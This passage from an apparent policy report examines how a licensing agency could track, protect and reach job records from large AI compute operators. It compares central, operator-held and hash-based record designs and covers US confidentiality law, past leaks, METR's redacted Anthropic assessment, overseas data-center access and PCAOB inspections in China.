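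Records would therefore have to be linked by the customer's identity. CAT's code works well for an American with one Social Security number, but the SEC concedes that a foreign customer who shows different government IDs to different brokers may end up with several codes. Three subsidiaries of one AI company would also have three tax numbers, so a code for compute customers would have to identify the ultimate owner. Its reliability would depend on each operator's ownership checks.

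The number of firms also differs. FINRA alone oversees more than 3,200 brokers, so regulators can't easily question all of them about one trader. Far fewer companies run very large AI facilities. No license for these operators exists yet, so the number of license holders is unknown, but if there were 20, an investigator could send them all the same question in an afternoon. Including resellers could raise the number to hundreds.

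The small number of operators also keeps the data manageable. If each of 20 operators started 10,000 jobs a day and recorded the start and end of each, a central database would receive 400,000 entries a day. CAT receives that many in less than a tenth of a second. A government could therefore afford a central store of job records, though it would still have to pay for staff and security. The risk of a break-in is a stronger objection than cost, because a single one could reveal what every large AI developer was doing.

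### One split run under three designs

Suppose a law requires a safety review before anyone trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer rents 4,000 H100s from Operator A on September 1, 2026, moves to Operator B after 30 days and to Operator C after another 30. If the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, each operator's share is:

4,000 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

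Each operator sees less than half the threshold amount of compute, but the three shares total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer passes the threshold on November 12, while using Operator C. This example assumes for now that all three operators have correctly identified the developer's owner.

With a central repository, every operator sends its job records to the agency each day. The agency's software adds up each owner's accelerator-hours and raises an alert on November 13. It can also search for patterns the database's designers did not anticipate, such as a job that ended at one operator just before another of equal size began elsewhere. The agency keeps its copies even if an operator goes bankrupt or edits its own.

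**Records held by operators.** The agency has no job records in advance, so the run goes unnoticed until someone becomes suspicious. Suppose a former employee of the developer contacts the agency in early December. On December 7 the agency asks all 20 operators for every job by companies with that owner. If they have ten business days to respond, as brokers do, the agency can add up the answers on December 21. The operators must use the same format and owner identifiers, or the agency will have the problem that regulators now have with blue sheets. The operators also learn from the query whom the agency is investigating, so the law should forbid them to warn the customer, just as it forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious-activity reports.

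**Hashes and totals.** Each Monday, every operator sends the agency a hash of its log and one line per owner, listing the owner's code and the accelerator-hours used. On November 16, the agency sees that one code's total across three operators has passed the threshold. It asks only those three for the detailed records and checks them against the hashes it holds. If each operator had 5,000 customers and each line took 50 bytes, all 20 operators together would send about 5 megabytes a week.

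| | Central store | Records held by operators | Hashes and totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of the split run | November 13 | A tip, with figures by December 21 | November 16 |
| Could an operator edit old records unnoticed? | No, the agency has copies | Yes, unless it deposits hashes elsewhere | No, the hashes would not match |
| Would the details survive an operator's collapse? | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
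| What would a leak from the agency expose? | Every customer's jobs | Only records from past inquiries | Coded owners and the size of their use |

The codes would hide small customers better than large ones. Only a few companies use millions of accelerator-hours a month, so anyone who stole the totals could probably guess which companies the largest ones belonged to.

None of the designs would show that the three rentals trained a single model, since an owner could instead have run three unrelated projects. An inspector would have to ask the developer for its saved models and check whether the first one saved at Operator C continued from the last one saved at Operator B.

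If the developer hides its ownership behind three shell companies, the automatic totals fail under every design. The agency could still search a central store for jobs that begin just as others end, but many legitimate rentals also follow that pattern. With only 20 operators, the agency could run nearly the same search without a central store by asking each operator for every job above 1,000 accelerators that started or ended that week.

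For a small group of licensed operators, hashes and totals look like the best choice. The agency would detect the split run only three days later than with a central store, and it would hold far less data worth stealing. CAT has moved partway in this direction by storing customers centrally under codes and leaving their names with brokers. A central store would make more sense if the license also covered hundreds of resellers, because the agency could no longer question everyone quickly. Even then, it could limit the store to large jobs, since a developer using 100 accelerators per job would need about 2,900 one-day jobs to reach 10^25 FLOP.

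## Protecting the confidentiality of workload records

The SEC made CAT safer by removing investors' names, but this would do much less for the customers of an AI facility, because the job records themselves contain the secrets. They include none of the prompts that make chatbot logs so private, so the danger is mostly commercial. Suppose a developer's rival learns that one account started a job on 50,000 H100s on October 1, 2026, and has booked them for 90 days. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips will perform:

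50,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If the developer uses about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a well-known ratio from published research, the model will have about 1.1 trillion parameters. This is a rough guess, because many developers use a different ratio. But the rival now knows roughly how large the next model will be and that its main training run should end around December 30. A coded name would do little to hide who is developing a model this large.

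Records of smaller jobs can reveal a developer's research priorities. If an account that used to run a few long jobs switches to thousands of short ones, the developer is probably testing new ideas, and the declared purposes may show which ones. An operator's full log also lists its customers, which would be useful information for a competing operator.

Government work is hard to hide, because if an operator leaves an intelligence agency's jobs out of the log, the hours they used will show up as unexplained in compute accounting. A license could let the operator log all classified hours as a single line, but then only inspectors with security clearances could check it.

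### Three ways the records can get out

The operator's own employees might misuse the records. Google, Amazon and Microsoft build AI models and rent machines to companies with competing models. Their billing staff already know a good deal about these rivals' computing. A license would also require the operator to ask about each job's purpose and keep the answers for years in a searchable form.

The regulator is another risk because its staff can leak records, hackers can steal them, and officials can take what they know to a new employer. In September 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The committee chair did not allege a leak, but asked what would prevent the sharing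 of commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains through its oversight.

The public can also obtain records through disclosure law or a lawsuit. A litigant may not need the regulator's copy, because it can ask a court to order the operator to produce the original, much as the news organizations did with OpenAI's logs.

### What US law protects

Three US laws would do most of the work, and all of them mainly restrain the government.

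| Law | What it covers | Whom it restrains | Who may still get the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets, operations, identities, confidential statistics and finances | Federal employees and a few others | Anyone to whom the law authorizes disclosure, including courts |
| Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | Members of the public who request agency records | Congress, other agencies and courts |
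| Confidentiality clause of the export-control statute | Information the government obtains under export law, including through recordkeeping duties | The Commerce Department, and the committees and auditors that receive the information | Congress, its auditors, other agencies, and the public if the Commerce Secretary finds release to be in the national interest |

The Trade Secrets Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, punishes unauthorized disclosure with a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The information it protects is broad enough to include job records. But it doesn't bind an operator's staff, and it binds private-sector workers only in special cases, such as a formal assignment to an agency. If an operator misused a customer's records, the customer would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary trade-secret law.

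Prosecutors must also prove that the employee knew a law, regulation or official policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. A licensing agency should therefore state in writing that job records are confidential. The act applies to someone "being an officer or employee", so it is unclear whether it covers an inspector who tells a new employer what the logs contained after resigning from the agency.

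The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, became much easier for companies to use after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments. Lower courts ordered disclosure because it would not cause stores "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

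Witnesses at the trial explained that a rival could use a store's food-stamp total to work out its overall sales. A developer's monthly accelerator-hours could be just as revealing, and under this ruling an agency that had promised secrecy could probably withhold them. Three justices dissented in part (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*) and would have required some showing of harm. The majority's test sets no time limit on protection, but the dissenters' approach would make old job records easier to obtain, because it is hard to see who would be hurt by disclosing the size of a training run from eight years ago.

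The Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government never promised to keep it private. A license could avoid the question by including that promise. Protection may also depend on who made the record, because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person". Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* discusses earlier decisions that treated accounts of dealings between the government and private companies as the government's own records, and suggests that *Argus Leader* may have cast doubt on them. An operator's log clearly comes from the operator, but the source of an inspector's power readings or an agency's estimate of unexplained hours is less clear, even though these could reveal the same secrets.

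Exemption 4 also only permits an agency to withhold records, whereas the export-control clause requires it to. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* covers information submitted or obtained in connection with "a recordkeeping or reporting requirement", so it would protect a job log that an operator gave to BIS under Part 762. If a new agency demanded the same log under a new licensing law, Congress would have to write a similar clause to give it the same protection.

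That clause still lets many officials see the records. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request them, but the committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO may see them too. Agencies that enforce export controls must give each other the information they need, and Commerce can share information with other agencies case by case. Export law also provides for reports on license applications that list the applicant, the end user, the estimated value and the decision (CustomsMobile).

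*42 USC 2167* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prohibit unauthorized disclosure of information that identifies a licensee's detailed security measures or its procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material. A compute license could include a similar rule for chip inventories, because a leaked inventory would show thieves where to find the chips.

### Leaks and break-ins at financial regulators

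The suspicious-activity reports that banks file have stronger legal protection than most business records, since unauthorized disclosure can bring five years in prison. Even so, a senior adviser at FinCEN gave a large number of them to a reporter. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing stories based on the leak, known as the FinCEN Files, which contained more than 2,100 reports on transactions worth over $2 trillion. The adviser pleaded guilty and received six months in prison.

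The leaked reports were less than 0.02 percent of those FinCEN received between 2011 and 2017. The leak did some good by showing that big banks had kept moving money for customers they themselves suspected. A leak of job records might likewise expose a dangerous project, but it would also expose other customers' plans.

In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had read its staff's emails, including some with sensitive details of banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had been able to read about 150,000 emails from some 100 accounts since mid-2023. It also reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by limiting what they shared with the regulator electronically. Even if a licensing agency secured its database, hackers could still steal job records that an inspector had attached to an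 email.

The Treasury had told Congress of another break-in in December 2024, which it attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. They got in through a software supplier and, according to Bloomberg, reached more than 400 computers and 3,000 files. Unpublished business information can also be valuable to traders. After hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016, the SEC accused traders of using stolen drafts of 157 earnings announcements to make at least $4.1 million. Such traders would presumably also want advance notice of a leading AI model.

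### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

These incidents are a good argument for keeping records away from the government. But limiting what outsiders can see means they have to take more on trust, as happened when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed Anthropic.

Anthropic gave METR data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The data included the computing used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

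Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right to remove material that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe many of them in a table. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation.

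An earlier disagreement shows why the underlying figures matter. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

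Anthropic has withheld the full assessment from a parliamentary committee as well as from the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for it on November 27, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a document of the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. The request is reasonable, because Anthropic's stated concern is that publication would help competitors, and a committee can read a document without publishing it. If the Commerce Department had held the material under the export-control statute, an American committee chair could have obtained it by asking.

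Companies don't always redact this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR information about the risk that AI agents inside those companies might go rogue. Except where the report notes otherwise, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may redact job records more heavily because these records reveal their pace of research and use of computing, both of which are central to their competition with other developers.

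### Remedies and what an inspector gives up

Separating staff is the only remedy aimed at the operator's own employees. The operator would let a small compliance team see customer files and job records, bar anyone who works on its own AI models from seeing them, and log each time someone opened a file. This takes no records away from the inspector, but it leaves fewer potential witnesses. If only six people can see which jobs ran, nobody else can notice that one is missing, and the engineers who could explain an odd entry may not be allowed to look at it.

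An operator could also report totals and thresholds instead of sending raw logs. It might tell the agency only that a customer had passed 10^25 FLOP, or report usage in broad bands. An inspector would not see the start times, chip counts or gaps between jobs, so couldn't tell whether 4,000 chips had worked together for a month or had run hundreds of unrelated experiments. Delaying reports by three months would protect product launches better, but the agency might learn of a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

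If inspectors read the full log at the facility and take no copies, hackers who break into the agency won't find it. Freedom-of-information requests won't reach it either, because they generally cover only documents that an agency has written or obtained. But the inspectors then can't compare one operator's records with another's, run the agency's own software on them or review them again in the office. A prosecutor would also need the original as evidence, perhaps years later. Inspectors should at least leave with a hash of everything they were shown, so that the operator can't pass off a different log in court.

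Outside auditors can see more than a company would give the government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's, since the company considers its computing and training information too sensitive to publish. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that six researchers received company laptops and office space, an arrangement Anthropic compared to bank examiners working inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A license should copy the narrow categories rather than the right to redact anything non-public.

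If an auditor reports only findings, the agency doesn't see the evidence and has to trust the auditor's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, because the science of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. That objection is weaker for job records, where an auditor can make a precise claim such as "The log leaves 0.8 percent of accelerator-hours unexplained" and a second auditor could repeat the calculation. It would still apply to a claim such as "The customer's project is low-risk," which would be as hard to check as anything in the METR assessment.

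Auditors also need legal duties of confidentiality and good security. The Trade Secrets Act would not normally bind them, but the next section of the U.S. Code applies to bank examiners "public or private". That section protects only borrowers' names and the collateral for their loans, so a licensing law would need to extend it to job records. Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges on it. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

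With cryptographic commitments, the operator deposits only hashes with the agency and opens individual records when an inspector asks. Job records, like very short prompts, are easy to guess from a plain hash. If a record contained only one of 5,000 customers and one of a million possible totals, a thief with an ordinary graphics card could try all five billion combinations within seconds. The operator should therefore add a long random number, different for each record:

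commitment = H(random number ‖ job record)

To open a record, the operator reveals the record and its random number, and the inspector recomputes the hash. The inspector can't browse the records, so a suspicious pattern across 300 entries stays hidden until someone opens them. Asking for particular entries would show the operator what the inspector suspects. Opening a large random sample alongside them would disguise the real target, but it would also expose more innocent customers' jobs. The operator could also lose or destroy a record and its random number, and the agency couldn't recover the record from the hash alone. The license would therefore have to treat a failure to open a record as a violation in itself.

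## Reaching records held in overseas data centers

A government can punish an operator for refusing to give access to its records only if it has some power over that operator. Suppose that in March 2027 an American company's data center in Johor, Malaysia, rents 1,024 H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. In June an inspector from BIS in Washington asks for the job records. The machines and the log are in Malaysia, the operator's parent is in the United States and the customer's parent is in China, so three governments may have a position on whether the inspector should get the records.

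| Route | Whom the inspector asks | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in an export license | The operator | The operator, at the risk of losing the license |
| CLOUD Act | The American parent, usually through a court | The judge; the parent, if it doesn't control the records |
| Treaty request | Malaysia's attorney general | The attorney general or a Malaysian court |
| Agreement between regulators | A Malaysian ministry | The ministry, as far as the agreement allows |
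| Inspection on site | The operator and the Malaysian government | Either of them |

### A condition in the export license

The November 2026 export rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, one of five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers especially prone to diversion. But it exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files certain reports. The Johor operator could therefore have received all its chips without a license, in which case BIS would have had no license to attach conditions to. Renting 1,024 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer does require a license because it exceeds the rule's threshold, but renting out 700 would not.

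The most useful condition would require the operator to keep an up-to-date copy of its log at its parent company's American office. The inspector could then obtain the copy with an ordinary domestic subpoena, without needing a foreign official to approve each request. The copy could still be false, so someone would occasionally have to check it against the machines in Johor.

### Know-your-customer duties for a recipient in China

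BIS already places conditions of this kind on some chips going to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, ended the presumption that it would deny licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter makes a series of certifications:

- The Chinese recipient has described how its know-your-customer checks will exclude military users and other prohibited parties.
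- The exporter has listed any intended remote users in China and seven other countries, or with a parent company there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory checks the chips' speed and memory, which are easy to measure. It is harder to check who will log in to them, so BIS relies on a description that the Chinese recipient gives the exporter and the exporter passes on. The certifications don't require anyone to keep job or login records. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't name the methods.

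A visit would be the obvious way to reach these records. However, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of a congressional committee's findings, explains that visits in China need the Chinese government's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, while American officers have up to five years in other countries. If those terms still apply, BIS would have to check chips shipped on January 15, 2027 by July 14, so its visit would miss a forbidden customer who signed up in August.

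BIS could also try to rent the chips under a false name and see whether the recipient asks for identification. That would test the procedures without needing anyone's permission, although it would reveal nothing about existing customers. Or BIS could license the chips in batches and approve each new batch only after checking the last one.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the chips delivered outside China. BIS confirmed in May that these companies need a license even for a subsidiary in Malaysia, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Johor, even though an American inspector could visit Johor much more easily.

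### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of March 2018. A provider of communication or computing services to the public must now produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. The parent of the Johor operator probably controls its subsidiary's log, so a valid order served in the United States would cover it.

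The CLOUD Act extended such orders to records held overseas but did not make them easier to get. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can subpoena a customer's name, address, means of payment, and session times and lengths. They generally need a court order for other records about the customer, which probably include the number of chips and the declared purpose. To issue the order, a judge must find specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. An inspector on a routine visit therefore couldn't use the CLOUD Act to read the whole log, but a prosecutor with evidence of an export violation could.

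An operator could also give another company control over its records. In 2015 Microsoft announced German data centers in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom would control access to customers' data, so that Microsoft couldn't hand the data over alone. A Malaysian partner could do the same in Johor. If BIS had issued a license, it could forbid such an arrangement.

If foreign law prohibits disclosure, an American judge weighs the two countries' interests and may still order it. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a fine of $1,825,000 against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had been slow to produce records from its Caribbean branches because of local secrecy laws.

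### Laws that block disclosure

If the data center were in Ireland instead, Article 48 of the GDPR would make a foreign court's or agency's order to disclose personal data enforceable only if the order rested on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. Other grounds in the GDPR can still permit a transfer abroad, but they are narrow, and a company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The operator therefore risks an American penalty if it withholds the records and a European one if it produces them.

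This conflict would affect the customer file more than the job log because the customer file contains personal details. An operator that kept names out of its job log could send the log to the US government with little risk under the GDPR, and leave the government to request the customer file through a treaty.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers more than personal data. Under Article 36, organizations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the government's approval. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and may lose its business license.

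Article 36 doesn't appear to cover the Johor log, because the operator stores it in Malaysia. It would cover the Chinese parent's papers in Beijing, including those that show who owns the subsidiary and what the job was for. The inspector could learn from the operator that 1,024 chips ran for two weeks, but would need the Chinese government's consent to check the customer's records of the job. For chips that BIS licenses for China under the January rule, an inspector would normally need that consent to see any of the recipient's records.

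### Treaty requests and agreements between regulators

The United States has had a legal-assistance treaty with Malaysia since 2009. American prosecutors can use it to ask Malaysia's attorney general for the records, which Malaysian authorities can then compel the operator to produce. But these treaties cover criminal cases rather than inspections, and they typically allow a country to refuse if the request would harm its security or if the conduct isn't a crime there. Renting chips to a Chinese company may well be legal in Malaysia. Requests are also slow. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that the American government took about ten months on average to answer the requests it received.

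The EU has a faster system for its own members. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one EU country can send an order directly to a service provider's office or representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it stores them. The issuing authority must notify authorities in the provider's country of most orders for content and the more sensitive metadata, and those authorities can refuse the orders on limited grounds. If an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU, the provider can object, and a court in the issuing country decides.

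After less than four months, there is little evidence of how well this works, and the first national statistics aren't due until 2027. The regulation wouldn't help the American inspector, because only EU authorities can issue the orders, and only for criminal matters. It is also unclear whether it covers companies that rent out accelerators, because it applies to a computing service only if storing data is a defining part of the service. That describes an ordinary cloud company better than one that rents bare machines. But a similar agreement between the United States and Malaysia would remove most of the delay.

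Regulators can also agree to help each other without a criminal case. More than 100 securities regulators have signed a common memorandum under which they obtain trading and bank records for one another. No similar agreement covers computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 mentions trade agreements that require several countries to match American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Those agreements could be a starting point.

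### Inspection on site

BIS already conducts end-use checks, which are visits to foreign companies to see what has become of American goods. Analysts in the United States pick a shipment, and an export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, arranges a visit with the host government. The officer looks for the goods and asks how the company uses them. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or, if the officer couldn't complete the check, "unverified".

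The Bureau of Industry and Security says it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of all the checks.

The number of officers is less clear. A June 2026 amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) puts it at 11 in 2025, with dozens of countries having no assigned officer. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12 and reports that BIS wanted 30. With 12 officers, each would have averaged about 135 checks that year. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS had 25 "enforcement officials" overseas and wanted 65, but that count may include other staff. Heritage Foundation's undated *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* says a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer would be responsible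 for the Johor data center.

BIS's own records of the checks are poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 157 the auditors reviewed for documentation, 111 had no shipping papers or other supporting evidence in the bureau's case system. For seven, staff couldn't find any documents, including the report of the visit. The audit also found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year. This low rate matters less for accelerators, because a few hundred visits could cover most of the world's large AI facilities.

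The usual check would establish whether the chips were in Johor. To find out who had used them, the officer would have to read the job log, and would probably need to bring someone who understood schedulers. The operator could refuse to open the log, and Malaysia could refuse the visit. Either refusal would lead to an "unverified" rating, but that rating has not always put a company on the internal watch list that BIS uses to screen license applications. In the audit, 94 checks were rated "unverified," and 15 of the companies involved were never added to the list.

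### How China opened its auditors' files

The closest precedent for an American inspector reading records that China wants to protect comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. PCAOB inspectors effectively could not work in China and Hong Kong for more than a decade. Chinese law also barred companies from giving securities documents to foreign regulators without approval.

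In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that China was obstructing its inspections of auditors, the SEC would have to ban trading in the companies those auditors served. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021, and on August 26, 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

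The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for complete access. It would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed. They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff tested these terms in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection* reports that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. The team chose KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PwC in Hong Kong, and deliberately included the kinds of audits China had withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. It began with five audits and added three as it learned more, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. The inspectors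 read thousands of pages and received copies in two batches, both on time. On December 15 the PCAOB withdrew its findings of obstruction.

With access to the papers, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, according to reports published in May 2023. In each deficient audit, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The PCAOB said such rates were not unexpected in places it was inspecting for the first time, so a compute regulator should probably expect bad records on its first visits too. Penalties followed, and *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* attributes two cases against PwC firms directly to what the inspectors had learned.

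Access has continued, though American officials have begun to question how good it is. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong auditor over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)). In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was "robust". *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. It was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) says the visit was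 part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement.

### Would chip supply give the same leverage?

The threat to delist companies worked partly because it was nearly automatic. Chinese officials knew how many years they had before delisting, and in late 2022 Congress shortened the period from three years to two. The PCAOB alone decided whether its conditions had been met, and it could reverse its decision at any time. The companies also had a great deal to lose, since few other markets could replace American investors.

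China could also limit what it gave up, because a company with sensitive papers could stop selling shares to Americans. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

Some evidence suggests that access to American technology gives similar leverage. By 2022 China had blocked end-use checks for more than two years. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a reason to put companies on the Entity List. A company could be listed if 60 days passed without a check (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022)). Over the next year BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use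 Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The timing suggests the threat worked, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that year, which would have made visits easier anyway.

Those checks were mostly to see whether a company still had the goods it had bought. Job records would show what Chinese AI developers were working on, so Beijing would probably guard them more closely. It might also accept losing the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia models, partly to help domestic chipmakers, whereas no Chinese official wanted to see Alibaba forced off the New York exchange. Chinese developers can also smuggle chips or rent them in other countries, which further weakens the threat of cutting off sales. A seller can withhold only future chips, so the leverage shrinks after a large delivery, while the threat of delisting remains for as long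 as a company is listed.

In the Johor case the United States has a much stronger position. The operator holds the job records, its parent is subject to American courts, and it will want new American chips every few years. Malaysia wants them too, and under the November rule countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. But cutting off a whole country over one missing log would be excessive and would hurt the American companies operating there, so Malaysian officials may doubt that BIS would do it.

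A smaller, more predictable penalty would be more credible. BIS could write the PCAOB's three conditions into the license for the Johor rental: BIS inspectors choose which jobs to inspect, see and copy the complete records, and interview the staff. If the operator or the Malaysian government prevented this for 60 days, the license to serve the Chinese customer would lapse. The operator would lose one customer rather than its supply of chips, and the Chinese parent would have a reason to support the inspection.
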